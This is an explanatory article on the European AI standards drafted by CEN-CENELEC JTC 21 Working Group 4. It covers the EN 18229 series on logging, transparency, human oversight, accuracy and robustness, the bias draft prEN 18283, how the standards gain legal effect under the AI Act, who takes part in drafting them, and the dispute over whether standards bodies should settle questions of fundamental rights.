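# CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Working Group 4: European standards on AI trustworthiness, bias and human oversight

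## What Working Group 4 is and how its standards get legal effect

Working Group 4 (WG 4), "Foundational and societal aspects", is a group of experts that drafts European standards on artificial intelligence. It belongs to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). Two private standards organisations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology), run JTC 21 together. The group's main work is the EN 18229 series on the trustworthiness of AI systems, which covers logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

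The same subjects appear in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The Act's main technical duties are stated in general terms and concern high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in listed uses such as recruitment, education or law enforcement, and AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The Act prescribes no method for this, but a standard can supply one. If the European Commission then publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the EU, a company that follows the standard may presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity is the main reason a seller of high-risk AI would monitor WG 4's drafts closely.

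### JTC 21 and its five groups

CEN and CENELEC set up a focus group on AI in December 2018, and JTC 21 began work on 1 June 2021, according to the European Commission. Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, holds the secretariat. The committee is three years older than the AI Act and has a wider remit, since CEN-CENELEC also gave it the task of adopting international AI standards and advising other technical committees. Organisations from more than 20 countries take part, according to *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by Danish Standards to a Council of the EU working party.

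JTC 21 had four working groups in 2023, by the count of ILNAS, Luxembourg's standards body, and later added a fifth for cybersecurity. The current division of labour is visible in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), for which the European Trade Union Confederation provides the secretariat:

- WG 1, the Strategic Advisory Group, coordinates. It is writing a guide to how the standards fit together, and it hosts a forum that looks for gaps and contradictions between the other groups' drafts.
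- WG 2, "Operational aspects", has risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
- WG 3, "Engineering aspects", has datasets, bias, an international standard on logging, and test methods for computer vision and language systems.
- WG 4 has the trustworthiness series and most of the work on ethics, fundamental rights and the environment.
- WG 5 has cybersecurity.

The bias standard, prEN 18283, thus sits with the engineers of WG 3, although its subject is as societal as anything in WG 4. (The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard, and an adopted one is an "EN".)

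Under CEN's rules, a convenor leads each working group and answers to the parent committee, which sets the specification and the timetable. A working group may also form task groups for a documented purpose and a limited time, but CEN asks it to consider proposing a new working group first. Only members of the working group may join its task groups. ETUC's February 2026 account of WG 4 covers its drafts and meetings but names neither a convenor nor any task groups. JTC 21's internal dashboard lists Piercosma Bisconti as project editor of the trustworthiness framework. The committee took the unusual step of publishing the dashboard in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

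### What the Commission asked for

The Commission can cite a standard only if it has first requested it. It first requested AI standards in May 2023, in decision C(2023)3215, also known as M/593, with a deadline of April 2025. The AI Act was then still a proposal. After the final Act had entered into force and CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025)3871, repealed and replaced the 2023 decision. It keeps the same ten subjects but ties them to the Act as adopted.

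The decision gives the new deadline as 31 August 2025, ten weeks after its own date, but Danish Standards told the Council working party it was August 2026. The later date is far more plausible, since the decision allows the two organisations two months just to update their work programme. The request expires on 28 February 2027. CEN-CENELEC's training course *From Policy to Practice* (2026) explains that after expiry the Commission has no legal framework for accepting standards under the request. Any amendment requires a new request.

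StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, assigns five of the request's ten subjects (3 to 7) to WG 4's trustworthiness framework. The table lists all ten with the corresponding articles of the Act and the groups responsible for the main drafts.

| Requested subject | AI Act | Group | Main drafts and standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk management | Article 9 | WG 2 | prEN 18228 |
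| 2. Data quality and governance | Article 10 | WG 3 | prEN 18284 (datasets), prEN 18283 (bias) |
| 3. Logging | Article 12 | WG 4, WG 3 | EN 18229 series, ISO/IEC 24970 |
| 4. Transparency towards deployers | Article 13 | WG 4 | EN 18229 series |
| 5. Human oversight | Article 14 | WG 4 | EN 18229 series |
| 6. Accuracy | Article 15(3) | WG 4, WG 3 | EN 18229 series, separate methods for vision and language |
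| 7. Robustness | Article 15(4) | WG 4 | EN 18229 series |
| 8. Cybersecurity | Article 15(5) | WG 5 | prEN 18282 |
| 9. Quality management | Article 17 | WG 2 | EN 18286 |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Article 43 | WG 2 | prEN 18285 |

Article 11, on technical documentation, has no standard of its own. The Commission wants the other standards to cover it, especially the quality management standard.

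The decision also sets rules for what the standards contain. Where applicable, a harmonised standard (one written at the Commission's request to support an EU law) must include test methods and objectively verifiable criteria. It must reflect the "state of the art", which here means accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research. Each standard also needs an Annex Z, a table that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act and lists any relevant requirements the standard omits.

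### From work item to citation

CEN and CENELEC can refuse a request. If they accept, they cannot attach conditions, such as conditions on funding, and they commit to delivering on time. JTC 21 then votes on a proposal for each piece of work, and an approved proposal becomes a work item with an editor and a working group. ETUC reported that all the requested projects had passed this stage by September 2024.

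In the working group, the editor prepares a working draft, the experts comment, and the editor proposes an answer to each comment. Experts can ask the group to reconsider an answer. In the last round before the enquiry on prEN 18229-1, the first part of WG 4's series, the revised text went out in December 2025, requests for reconsideration closed on 4 January, and the group reviewed them in meetings on 7 and 9 January. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and explain what the Act requires, but they have no vote and do not draft.

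For the AI Act standards, the Commission also assesses before the public enquiry whether a draft could qualify as a harmonised standard. Its representatives confirmed this at the committee's November 2025 plenary, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

During the enquiry, national standards bodies invite comments on the draft from anyone in their country, including non-members. Some national comment periods close before the European deadline. The national bodies also vote, and a draft must meet two thresholds, one for the number of members in favour and one for their share weighted by population. The quality management standard, prEN 18286, was the first of the requested standards to reach the enquiry. In January 2026 it missed both thresholds and drew 1,288 comments, and WG 2 scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to address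 them. By July 2026, ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) nevertheless listed it among the published standards. This suggests that a failed enquiry vote can delay a draft by some months without ending it.

Once the working group has resolved the comments, the national members hold a formal vote. Organisations that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers may comment at this stage, as they may during the enquiry. If the vote succeeds, CEN and CENELEC ratify the standard and it becomes an EN. Companies can then buy and apply it, but they gain no legal advantage until its reference appears in the Official Journal, because compliance gives no presumption of conformity before then. The European Commission made this point to the European Ombudsman, who had opened an inquiry into AI standard-setting in September 2025.

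The Commission alone makes the last decision. It checks the final text against the Act and the request, and if the text satisfies both, it adopts a decision that publishes the standard's reference. This publication is called citation. The European Parliament or a member state may still object formally, after which the Commission keeps, restricts or withdraws the reference.

The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. A provider that followed a cited standard on logging, for example, would still have to show by other means that people can oversee its system. Using the standard is also voluntary. The Act's requirements are binding, but a provider may meet them in another way. It must then demonstrate compliance without the presumption, which gives it a strong incentive to follow the standard.

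### Borrowing from international standards

Much of JTC 21's catalogue comes from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. By ILNAS's count, SC 42 had 44 published standards in July 2026 and JTC 21 had 18. JTC 21's stated policy is to build on international work wherever possible, to save time and limit divergence. It can adopt a finished SC 42 text as a European standard, or develop a text in parallel with SC 42, usually with the international side in the lead. ISO/IEC 24970 on logging was developed in parallel. Where neither option suits, the committee writes what its members call a "homegrown" standard. JTC 21 declined joint development for risk management and for trustworthiness, citing specific features of the European context, so WG 4's most important drafts are homegrown.

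Adoption as an EN does not make an international standard harmonised. The 2025 decision allows a harmonised standard to be based on an ISO or IEC text only if the text is compatible with the Act's purpose, definitions and obligations. The Commission has applied that test strictly. It considered ISO/IEC 42001, a widely known management standard for organisations that use or develop AI, for Article 17, and rejected it because its concept of risk and the aims of its management system differ fundamentally from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation judges against its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and harm includes harm to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 later put ISO/IEC 42001 to an enquiry anyway, for adoption as a European standard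 with no role in proving compliance with the Act.

The problem extends to the definition of an AI system in the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989. SC 42 published the standard in 2022, and JTC 21 adopted it through WG 4 as EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023. An amendment on generative AI was approved, with comments, in late 2025. The 2022 text defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts or decisions for "human-defined objectives". Article 3 of the Act adds a requirement that the system infer from its input how to generate outputs, but is looser about objectives, which may be explicit or implicit. Software that only executes rules written by people could therefore fit the ISO definition and fall outside the Act.

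ISO/IEC 22989 and the Act also define "provider" differently. The ISO standard distinguishes an "AI producer", who designs and develops AI systems, from an "AI provider", who offers products or services that use AI. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A bank that uses a purchased credit-scoring system in its lending service could be a provider under the ISO standard, but under the Act it is a deployer, with different and lighter duties.

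Under the Commission's decision, the terminology in harmonised standards should build on international standards as far as possible, but it may not contradict a definition in the Act. If a standard's definition differs from the Act's without contradicting it, the foreword and Annex Z must say so, and Annex Z must state that the Act's definition prevails. The decision also defines "accuracy" as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed, with statistical accuracy as only one possible measure of that capability.

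### WG 4's work outside the request

Part of WG 4's programme is not eligible for citation because the Commission did not ask for it. JTC 21's 2024 dashboard listed these items separately as lower-priority work.

EN 18274:2026, on the competence of professional AI ethicists, is the furthest along, and ILNAS lists it as published. It sets out the knowledge, skills and attitudes an ethicist needs, including a strong understanding of European values and fundamental rights. Two technical specifications are in preparation, one on tools for handling ethical issues during an AI system's life cycle and one on training organisations in AI ethics. WG 4 is also drafting a technical report on impact assessment in the context of fundamental rights. Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to carry out such an assessment, but the Commission's request does not cover Article 27, so following the report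 will not create a presumption that a deployer has complied.

The group has produced a 31-page technical report that sets out a framework for quantifying the environmental impact of AI over its life cycle. iTeh Standards' catalogue page, *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 4*, describes the framework as also covering emissions that AI helps to avoid elsewhere. A full standard on evaluating environmental impact, prEN 18287, is under development.

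## What the drafts cover: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and bias

### From one framework to five parts

WG 4 first planned to cover all five of its requested subjects in a single standard, the "AI trustworthiness framework". Its Task Group 3 wrote a working draft, which was sent to national experts on 12 November 2024 for four weeks of comments. According to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), the draft set high-level requirements for AI systems and served as an entry point to more detailed standards on datasets, logging, cybersecurity and other subjects. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry from Germany's standards body, adds that the document would contain a method for adapting the requirements to particular stakeholders, domains or applications.

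The plan partly resembles the VCIO (values, criteria, indicators and observables) model, which the AI Ethics Impact Group, a German-led group of researchers, published in 2020. A value such as transparency is too abstract to check directly, so the model divides it into criteria, such as whether the origin of the training data is documented. Indicators turn each criterion into questions, and observables are the possible answers, which an assessor can rank from better to worse. An early proposal for a standard on "AI trustworthiness characterization", which BSI, the UK's standards body, put online, also breaks each characteristic of trustworthiness down into a list. This resemblance does not show that VCIO influenced the framework, and the current drafts follow the articles of the AI Act instead.

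The framework was split up in stages. By May 2025, accuracy and robustness had moved to a Part 2, while Part 1 kept logging, transparency and human oversight. In February 2026, ETUC still described the framework as having two parts. Serbia's standards body, ISS, recorded a new Part 3 on "Transparency and human oversight" on 11 March, the first day of a JTC 21 plenary (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). By the end of May, Part 1 covered only logging and Part 3 covered only human oversight.

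Part 2 now covers transparency, but catalogues still give it different titles. An older ISS entry calls it "Accuracy and robustness", StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* calls it "Transparency", and DIN prints the old title above an abstract about transparency. The work item, JT021047, probably began as accuracy and robustness and kept its number when its subject changed. ILNAS listed Part 2 as transparency in July 2026, and on 4 August DIN began separate projects for accuracy (its Part 4) and robustness (its Part 5).

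| Part of EN 18229 | Subject | AI Act | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Article 12 | Public enquiry opened 28 May 2026, with 27 July listed as its closing date |
| 2 | Transparency | Article 13 | German enquiry draft listed as a January 2027 edition |
| 3 | Human oversight | Article 14 | German enquiry ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Article 15(3) | In preparation, German project begun 4 August 2026 |
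| 5 | Robustness | Article 15(4) | In preparation, German project begun 4 August 2026 |

Part 1 reached the enquiry more than 15 months after the due date of 12 February 2025 listed in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The closing date in the table comes from ISS, whose entry gives no vote result. BSI published the UK draft of Part 3, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 30 July. DIN published the German draft eight days later, and DIN's entry gives no vote result either. DIN dates its draft editions about a month ahead (the July edition of Part 1 appeared on 5 June), so its January 2027 edition of Part 2 could appear in December 2026.

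Because of the split, each part can now be cited separately, so a provider might gain the presumption of conformity for logging while the robustness standard is still unfinished.

### Logging

Article 12 requires that a high-risk AI system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a database. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

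Providers of all other high-risk systems must decide for themselves which events to log. Part 1 gives them a procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a free sample of the enquiry draft, shows its outline. The draft explains what an event is, links its general requirements to levels of traceability, and sets requirements for identifying the events to log and continually reassessing that choice. Separate subclauses cover events for each purpose in Article 12, including hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications and the deployer's monitoring. Others cover storage, retention, privacy and protection of the logs. DIN's contents list also shows tables of traceability levels and events to log.

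These headings show which subjects the draft regulates, but not how strictly. The sample stops partway through the definitions, so only people who obtain the full draft can read the retention rules and the traceability levels. In the visible definitions, Part 1 copies "provider" and "deployer" almost word for word from the Act, which avoids the conflict with the vocabulary of ISO/IEC 22989.

Part 1 incorporates some or all of the content of three other documents into its requirements: the quality management standard EN 18286, the risk management draft prEN 18228, and ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging. ISO/IEC 24970 describes common logging capabilities and an information model (a shared structure for the recorded data). It applies to AI systems generally, whereas Part 1 selects events according to the purposes in Article 12. A company would therefore probably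 use ISO/IEC 24970 to build its logging function and Part 1 to decide what that function must record for the Act.

The European enquiry on ISO/IEC 24970 ran until 10 February 2026, and ILNAS still listed the standard as under development in July. ETUC expects it to support Article 12 "at least in part", if the Commission assesses it favourably.

### Transparency towards deployers

Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk AI system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to come with clear, complete and correct instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and the foreseeable circumstances in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also describe the human oversight measures and, where relevant,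 how to collect, store and interpret the logs. When appropriate, they must report how the system performs for specific groups of people.

Most of these items leave room for judgement. For example, the Act does not specify when reporting performance by group is "appropriate" or how finely a provider should divide the groups. Part 2 could include these details, but its public abstract describes only terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the transparency of AI systems in any sector.

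More is known about a related international standard, ISO/IEC 12792, which SC 42 published in 2025. It is a taxonomy that names and defines the information someone might disclose about an AI system. According to DIN's *Information technology*, it also describes how each piece of information serves different stakeholders' objectives. Such a taxonomy helps a provider and a deployer mean the same thing by "intended purpose" or "training data", but does not by itself oblige the provider to disclose either.

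WG 4 handles the European adoption of the ISO/IEC 12792 taxonomy, for which DIN lists a draft from June 2024. According to *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), a slide deck by WG 3's convenor, the June 2025 version of WG 3's dataset standard took its terms for releasing a dataset from ISO/IEC 12792. Part 2 may well borrow from the taxonomy too, though its abstract does not mention it.

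### Human oversight

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

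DIN's contents list for Part 3 is more informative than anything public about Part 2. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The provider chooses among measures as part of risk management, and the draft has subclauses on the time within which a person must react, on overload, and on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. This last heading suggests that the draft accepts systems that act faster than any person can, under conditions that are not public.

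The draft appears to go further than the Act on automation bias. Article 14 requires that overseers be enabled to remain aware of the bias, which a provider might try to satisfy with a warning in the manual. Part 3 has one subclause on awareness and another on testing for automation bias. A test could show that overseers approve wrong outputs despite the warning. How demanding the testing is will depend on the method and the pass mark, if there is one.

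The draft has separate subclauses on the powers to disregard, override and reverse an output, followed by one on "safe state transition", its counterpart to the stop button. Another subclause limits the residual risk (the risk that remains after other safeguards) where a measure depends on the deployer. This could prevent a provider from relying on deployers to catch a serious design problem.

Biometric identification again gets extra rules. The Act generally forbids deployers from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with a possible exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Part 3 adds subclauses on technical measures that prevent the release of unreviewed identifications and on keeping the reviewers independent of each other.

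### Accuracy and robustness

Less public information is available about Parts 4 and 5 than about the other parts. On 28 and 30 January 2026, WG 4 reviewed the last requests for reconsideration of a combined draft on accuracy and robustness, which it planned to send to the Commission soon afterwards. The draft was later split into two parts. StandICT.eu's abstract for Part 4 uses the same wording as those for the other parts, with "accuracy" as the subject.

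WG 3 is preparing more specific methods alongside these drafts. ISO/IEC 23282 explains how to select, carry out and interpret evaluations of the quality of results from systems that process language, and includes requirements for quantitative metrics. A separate draft, prEN 18281, covers similar material for computer vision. The 2024 framework draft referred readers to both for detail on accuracy, so Part 4 will probably stay general and leave the choice of metrics in these two fields to those documents.

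### Bias

WG 3, not WG 4, is responsible for the bias standard, prEN 18283, as DIN's German catalogue entry for it, *Artificial Intelligence*, shows. WG 3's experts reviewed the draft at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and aimed to submit it to the Commission by 15 June. DIN lists a draft edition for November 2026. On DIN's usual schedule, that edition would have appeared in early October, but the entry does not show that an enquiry has opened.

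The standard's legal basis is Article 10, on data. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. According to its abstract, the draft also covers bias that arises from an algorithm's design.

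Its scope may be narrower than the law in another respect. According to the abstract, the scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged against what the two specified for the system. ETUC describes the draft more restrictively, saying that it "addresses" bias that the provider or deployer does not intend. Article 10 has no such condition. Suppose an employer asks for a tool that prefers applicants without career breaks. The preference is intended, but it could disadvantage women. If the standard covered only unintended bias, a provider could comply without examining this preference. The abstract's verb "includes" and its phrase "in the context of the AI Act" allow a wider reading, so whether the standard covers such cases will depend on the final wording of its scope.

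By June 2025 the draft had a full structure. Davenport's clause list runs from how bias appears in systems and datasets, with examples, to requirements for managing it and a process for assessing it. The last clauses cover methods for reducing bias and its impact, with raw data and annotations (the labels people attach to data) treated separately. Davenport wrote "help welcomed" beside the heading "Measures of bias", so the choice of measures was probably still open.

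JTC 21 has adopted two international documents that cover much of the same material. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report from 2021, describes sources of bias and, in the words of BSI's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making*, "measurement techniques and methods for assessing bias". Its contents list (ISO/IEC, 2021) puts automation bias and societal bias among the human sources and treats bias in data separately. ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), follows a system from the first consultation of stakeholders to its disposal, and includes techniques for adjusting both data and training. *Standardised bias?*, in Internet Policy Review, stresses that TS 12791 is a technical specification and not a full standard.

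prEN 18283 likely borrows from the two documents, because its sequence of sources, assessment and treatment matches what they cover together and it uses their term "unwanted bias". Neither the abstract nor Davenport's clause list credits either document, so the public record does not show which measures or techniques the draft takes from them.

Measuring bias often requires sensitive data. To compare results by ethnicity, for example, a provider must know or estimate people's ethnicity. In June 2025, Article 10(5) allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. WG 3 was not standardising that paragraph, Davenport said, because it gave a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and because the committee lacked prior work to build on and the knowledge to turn a phrase like "strictly necessary" into a standard. Amendments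 in July 2026 moved the rule to a new Article 4a. According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendments extended the rule to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models but kept the "strictly necessary" test, although the Commission had proposed a looser one.

### An illustration: a tool that screens CVs

In an invented example, a company sells a CV-screening tool to an employer, who uses it to choose whom to interview. Of 500 men and 500 women who apply, the tool selects 150 men (30%) and 100 women (20%). The gap is 10 percentage points, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.67. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the Act's requirements will apply to such a tool from 2 December 2027, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

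**Logging.** The provider would have to decide which events to log for the purposes in Article 12. It could sensibly record the time of each screening run, the model version, the employer's criteria, each applicant's score, and every case in which a recruiter changed the outcome. A new model version could indicate a substantial modification, and a sudden change in scores could indicate a risk. The log might not include applicants' sex, in which case someone would have to link it to other records to calculate the ratio.

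The instructions for use would state which jobs the tool is meant for, how accurate it is and by what metric, and how the employer should read a score. They should also report the difference between men and women if the provider found it in testing, because performance for specific groups is on the Article 13 list. If career breaks lower the scores, the employer needs to know that too.

**Measurement.** The selection rates are only a starting point. Suppose that careful interviews of all 1,000 applicants later showed who was qualified, and that 135 of the selected men and 90 of the selected women were. The same selection rates are compatible with very different errors:

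| Qualified applicants | Qualified men selected | Qualified women selected |
|---|---|---|
| 180 men and 120 women | 135 of 180 (75%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| 150 men and 150 women | 135 of 150 (90%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |

In the first case the tool finds qualified men and women equally often. In the second it misses 60 qualified women and 15 qualified men. A provider that reported only the ratio of 0.67 would not reveal which case applied. Sample size also matters, because with ten applicants in each group the same rates would mean three men and two women, a difference that chance could easily produce.

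**Oversight.** A recruiter should be able to disregard a score, override it by adding an applicant to the interview list, or reverse a rejection that has already gone out. If the tool sends rejections automatically each night, the recruiter has only until then to intervene, and a weekly review of rejected CVs might also be needed. To test for automation bias, the provider could insert CVs with deliberately wrong scores and count how many the recruiters catch. According to a summary by VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the employer must follow the instructions, carry out the oversight measures, check that the input data it controls are relevant and representative, and suspend use if a risk or malfunction arises.

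None of these figures can establish whether the result is unlawful, because EU equality law sets no fixed ratio below which a selection counts as discrimination. A neutral rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. If the tool marks applicants down for career breaks, a court would ask whether the job requires unbroken experience. Equal rates of 75% would not settle this, because the interviewers who judged who was "qualified" may also have marked applicants down for career breaks.

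## Who takes part, and the dispute over fundamental rights

### How experts join and who votes

Most experts join WG 4 through a national standards body. They first join the national committee that follows JTC 21, and the national body then appoints them to WG 4. In Sweden the committee is SIS/TK 421. White and Larsson (2025), in *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, told colleagues at Lund University that any employee could get involved, since the university's AI network had supported membership of that committee. People outside the committees see little of the work because unfinished projects are confidential, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers interested readers to their national standards body.

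The other route is through European organisations that CEN and CENELEC accept as partners, which send their own experts. Four of these, the Annex III organisations, represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. They are named after Annex III of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standard-setting, not the AI Act's Annex III, which lists high-risk uses.

Working groups decide by consensus, and only the national bodies vote later, at the enquiry and the formal vote. A consumer expert can therefore argue for a stricter clause in WG 4 but must also win over national committees, where consumers may have no representative. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that, according to the Annex III organisations, fragmented participation at national level reduces their impact in Europe.

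### The organisations with EU funding

The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman also describes what each of the four does in JTC 21 and how much EU money it receives.

| Organisation | Represents | Part in JTC 21 | Average EU grants per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | Convenes WG 2 (risk, quality management, conformity assessment) | €1.65 million |
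| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in all working groups | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | Follows the requested standards, with little technical input | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | Leads the Inclusiveness task group and is active in several working groups | €366,000 |

The grants fund all of each organisation's standards work, so they do not show how much each spends on AI. ANEC set up its own task force on AI and consumers in April 2025. ECOS may do more work on WG 4's environmental drafts than the table suggests, because the Commission described only work on the requested standards.

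Other groups take part without Annex III status. The Commission names three as active: Equinet, the network of Europe's national equality bodies; 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms for bias. Equinet's members handle discrimination complaints, an experience few engineers have. A January 2026 memorandum also links the standards organisations with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, but it does not change the rule that only national bodies vote.

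JTC 21 created its Inclusiveness task group in January 2023, after SBS and ETUC proposed it. A representative of ETUC chairs the group, and one from ANEC recently became co-chair. SBS, some civil society organisations, a few companies and the Commission attend its monthly meetings. The group helps produce ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers by early 2026, and it surveyed JTC 21's experts in 2025. It then proposed measures to make the process more inclusive, but posted them and the survey results on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, which requires a personal login.

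### Two counts of the membership

The Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the technology industry dominates AI standard-setting. Two months later, the Inclusiveness task group began its survey, which the Commission cites as evidence of a more balanced membership.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Inclusiveness task group |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2025 | Survey began on 14 March 2025 |
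| People covered | 143 members of JTC 21 whom the group identified | Experts in JTC 21's working groups |
| Method | Outside analysis of members' affiliations | Questionnaire on nationality, gender and interests represented, among other things |
| Result | 55% from companies or consultancies, 9% from civil society | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |

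The 55% consists of 54 people from companies and 24 from consultancies, according to Euronews (2025). In its questions to the Commission, Corporate Europe Observatory put academia at 16%, which leaves about a fifth of the members in other categories.

The treatment of consultants could explain why the two results seem to conflict. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them with business, but the survey had a category for independents, which a self-employed consultant might reasonably choose. If the 65 people whom Corporate Europe Observatory placed outside business also fell outside business in the survey, only seven of the 24 consultants would have to call themselves independent for the non-business side to have a majority, 72 of 143.

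The two counts may also cover different people. CEN-CENELEC's platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them, so Corporate Europe Observatory must have found affiliations another way and may have missed members with no public link to the committee. The questionnaire would overrepresent civil society if civil society experts were more willing to answer a survey about inclusiveness. Outsiders cannot check this because the Commission's reply gives neither a response rate nor a figure for each category.

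The largest technology companies did not have a majority in either count. According to Euronews, Microsoft and IBM had four committee members each, Google at least three and Amazon two. Together they had at least 13 people, or 9% of the total, the same share that Corporate Europe Observatory found for all civil society groups combined.

Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. A company can pay someone to attend every meeting, while a volunteer from a charity may read only the drafts closest to their subject. A consultant's clients may matter more than the category the consultant is counted under, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients. The Commission considers a large role for industry reasonable, because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards.

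### Cost and complexity for small firms

Small firms have an unusually strong formal position in JTC 21, since SBS convenes the group that writes three of the main requested standards. Their difficulty is the time and money needed to take part. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012 found that EU funding covers most of the Annex III organisations' costs. It also recorded their complaints about how long the processes take, what participation costs, how the standards bodies are governed, and how few people know about standards or have the skills to work on them. WG 2 met for five days in London and WG 3 held a three-day workshop in Delft, each to work on a single draft. A ten-person company sending an expert to either would take a tenth of its staff away from paid work.

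A small firm that does not help draft the standards still has to obtain and understand them. Part 1 of EN 18229 on logging draws requirements from three other documents, so a provider would need all four texts to apply it fully. KAN (2025), Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, wants participation to be free of charge and the documents to be freely available.

A shorter standard would not necessarily cost small firms less, because a start-up may have to pay a consultant to find out what a vague requirement such as "appropriate" testing means. Vague rules suit companies with legal departments that can defend their own interpretation, and Corporate Europe Observatory accuses the largest companies of favouring light rules that are hard to enforce. Small firms and rights groups therefore share an interest in precise requirements, even if they disagree about how demanding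 those should be.

### Should standards decide questions of rights?

EU product law has long divided the work between legislators and standards bodies. As *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains, the law sets "essential requirements" and leaves companies some freedom in how to meet them. Standards supply the technical means. This method works well when engineers can measure the regulated property, such as the force needed to break a small part off a toy. The AI Act applies it to discrimination and human oversight, where people disagree about what to measure and how much is enough.

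*Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory makes a similar case. In *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), the press release for its report, the campaigner Bram Vranken called it "deeply problematic" to delegate public policy on AI to a private body.

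Galvagna's objections about expertise and legitimacy call for different remedies. JTC 21 can improve its expertise by recruiting people who know equality law, and Equinet's presence is a start. Legitimacy is harder to supply because it depends on who is entitled to decide. Even if human rights lawyers drafted the standards, the national members of a private organisation would still vote on them.

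The Commission answers that public authorities keep control because legislators set the requirements and the Commission checks the finished standard before citing it. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that rights in a product safety law might look like "a new challenge" for standards, but it saw this as something to address in the drafting. The Act's open wording weakens this answer. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and several quite different standards could meet that requirement. The Commission has said that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text meets the legal requirements. The committee therefore chooses among the acceptable versions.

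The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, shares this view of the task. In her September 2025 letter opening an inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices" about high-risk systems.

If rights were taken out of the standards, companies would at first make these choices themselves, rather than Parliament or the courts. A company that sells a CV-screening tool would still have to test it for bias before sale, but it would choose which groups to compare, which measure to use and what gap to accept. For recruitment and most of the other uses in the AI Act's Annex III, the provider also assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. Regulators or courts might correct a bad choice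 later, after the tool had rejected applicants. With a common standard, companies at least have to answer the same questions, and critics have a text they can challenge.

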